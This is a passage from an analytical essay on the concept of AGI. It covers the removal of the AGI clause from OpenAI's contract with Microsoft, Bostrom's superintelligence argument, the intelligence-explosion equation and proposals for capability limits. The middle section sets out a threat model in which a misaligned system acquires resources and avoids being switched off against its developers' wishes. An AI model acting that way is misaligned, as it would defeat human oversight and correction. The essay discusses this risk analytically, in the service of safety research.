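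Two months later, on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that dropped the clause and didn't mention AGI. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft published the same terms.

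Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause was dead, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* also called the phrase an apparent reference to the clause. Brockman later confirmed this at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, where he said that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (*The New Stack*, quoted in Siegler (2026), *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

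Siegler concludes that AGI has become a marketing term. The history of the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft supports a narrower version of Aguilera Briones's claim about vagueness and power. A vague term is convenient in an announcement because each listener can take it to mean what they hope for, but it is risky in a contract because either side could lose billions in a dispute over its meaning. OpenAI and Microsoft first tried to settle the meaning with a sum of money, then with a panel, and finally removed the term. By the time Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era", the phrase had no effect on what either company owed the other, though this doesn't show that he was insincere.

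### Whether arguments about dangerous AI need the concept

Oldenburg and colleagues associate the fear of superintelligence with realism, citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence by its performance, as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". A machine made of a thousand unrelated programs would qualify if together they performed well enough. A pluralist could accept this definition, as long as "exceeds" means doing better in each domain rather than having more of some common quantity.

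Bostrom's main argument for danger doesn't require such a quantity either. Developers may fail to give a powerful system the goals they intended. Whatever its goals are, the system will probably achieve more of them if it has money and computers and if nobody switches it off. If it is much better than people at planning and acting, it may acquire these resources and avoid being switched off against their wishes. Critics can question each step, for example whether future systems will pursue goals over long periods. Showing that intelligence is many abilities wouldn't refute any step, since a system could have all the abilities the argument mentions.

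The argument doesn't require superiority in virtually all domains. Bostrom identified a few especially important skills, including strategy, hacking, social manipulation and technological research. A system that excelled at these could be dangerous even if it couldn't count coffee mugs in a photograph. Aguilera Briones similarly asks for a definition only where something depends on the label, as in announcements and contracts, and says that research on systems' behavior and risks can proceed without one.

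Whether abilities improve together still matters for safety. If hacking skill comes only from training on hacking, developers can leave that training out. If one underlying ability governs many tasks, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" world, a company that improves its model's mathematics may unintentionally make it better at hacking. Safety researchers therefore need to know how skills affect one another, but they don't need to decide whether to call the result "general intelligence".

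Claims about how fast AI could improve depend more heavily on a scale. Bostrom described a possible *intelligence explosion*, in which a system gets better at improving itself, with the equation

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

Here $I$ is the system's intelligence, $O$ is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving it, and $R$ is how hard the system is to improve. If the system supplies most of that effort itself, $O$ grows in proportion to $I$. If $R$ also stays the same, $I$ grows exponentially, perhaps from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 in successive years.

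But someone else could measure the same system by the number of doublings, and its intelligence would rise from 0 to 1 to 2 to 3, which is steady progress rather than an explosion. Intelligence has no natural unit, so neither scale is the correct one. The argument works better if $I$ stands for something people can count, such as how many research projects of a given kind a system completes in a month. It is then about skill at AI research, which a system could have without being good at everything else.

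The choice of measure is also a practical problem for anyone who wants to limit AI. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 30 November 2026) reported that Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards before each step up. Suppose the laboratories enforced a limit of 60 on the average of a model's scores for hacking and writing. A model that scored 60 on both would be within the limit, but so would one that scored 90 for hacking and 30 for writing. Separate limits on hacking, manipulation and AI research would rule out the second model, and the laboratories could set them without agreeing on what general intelligence is.
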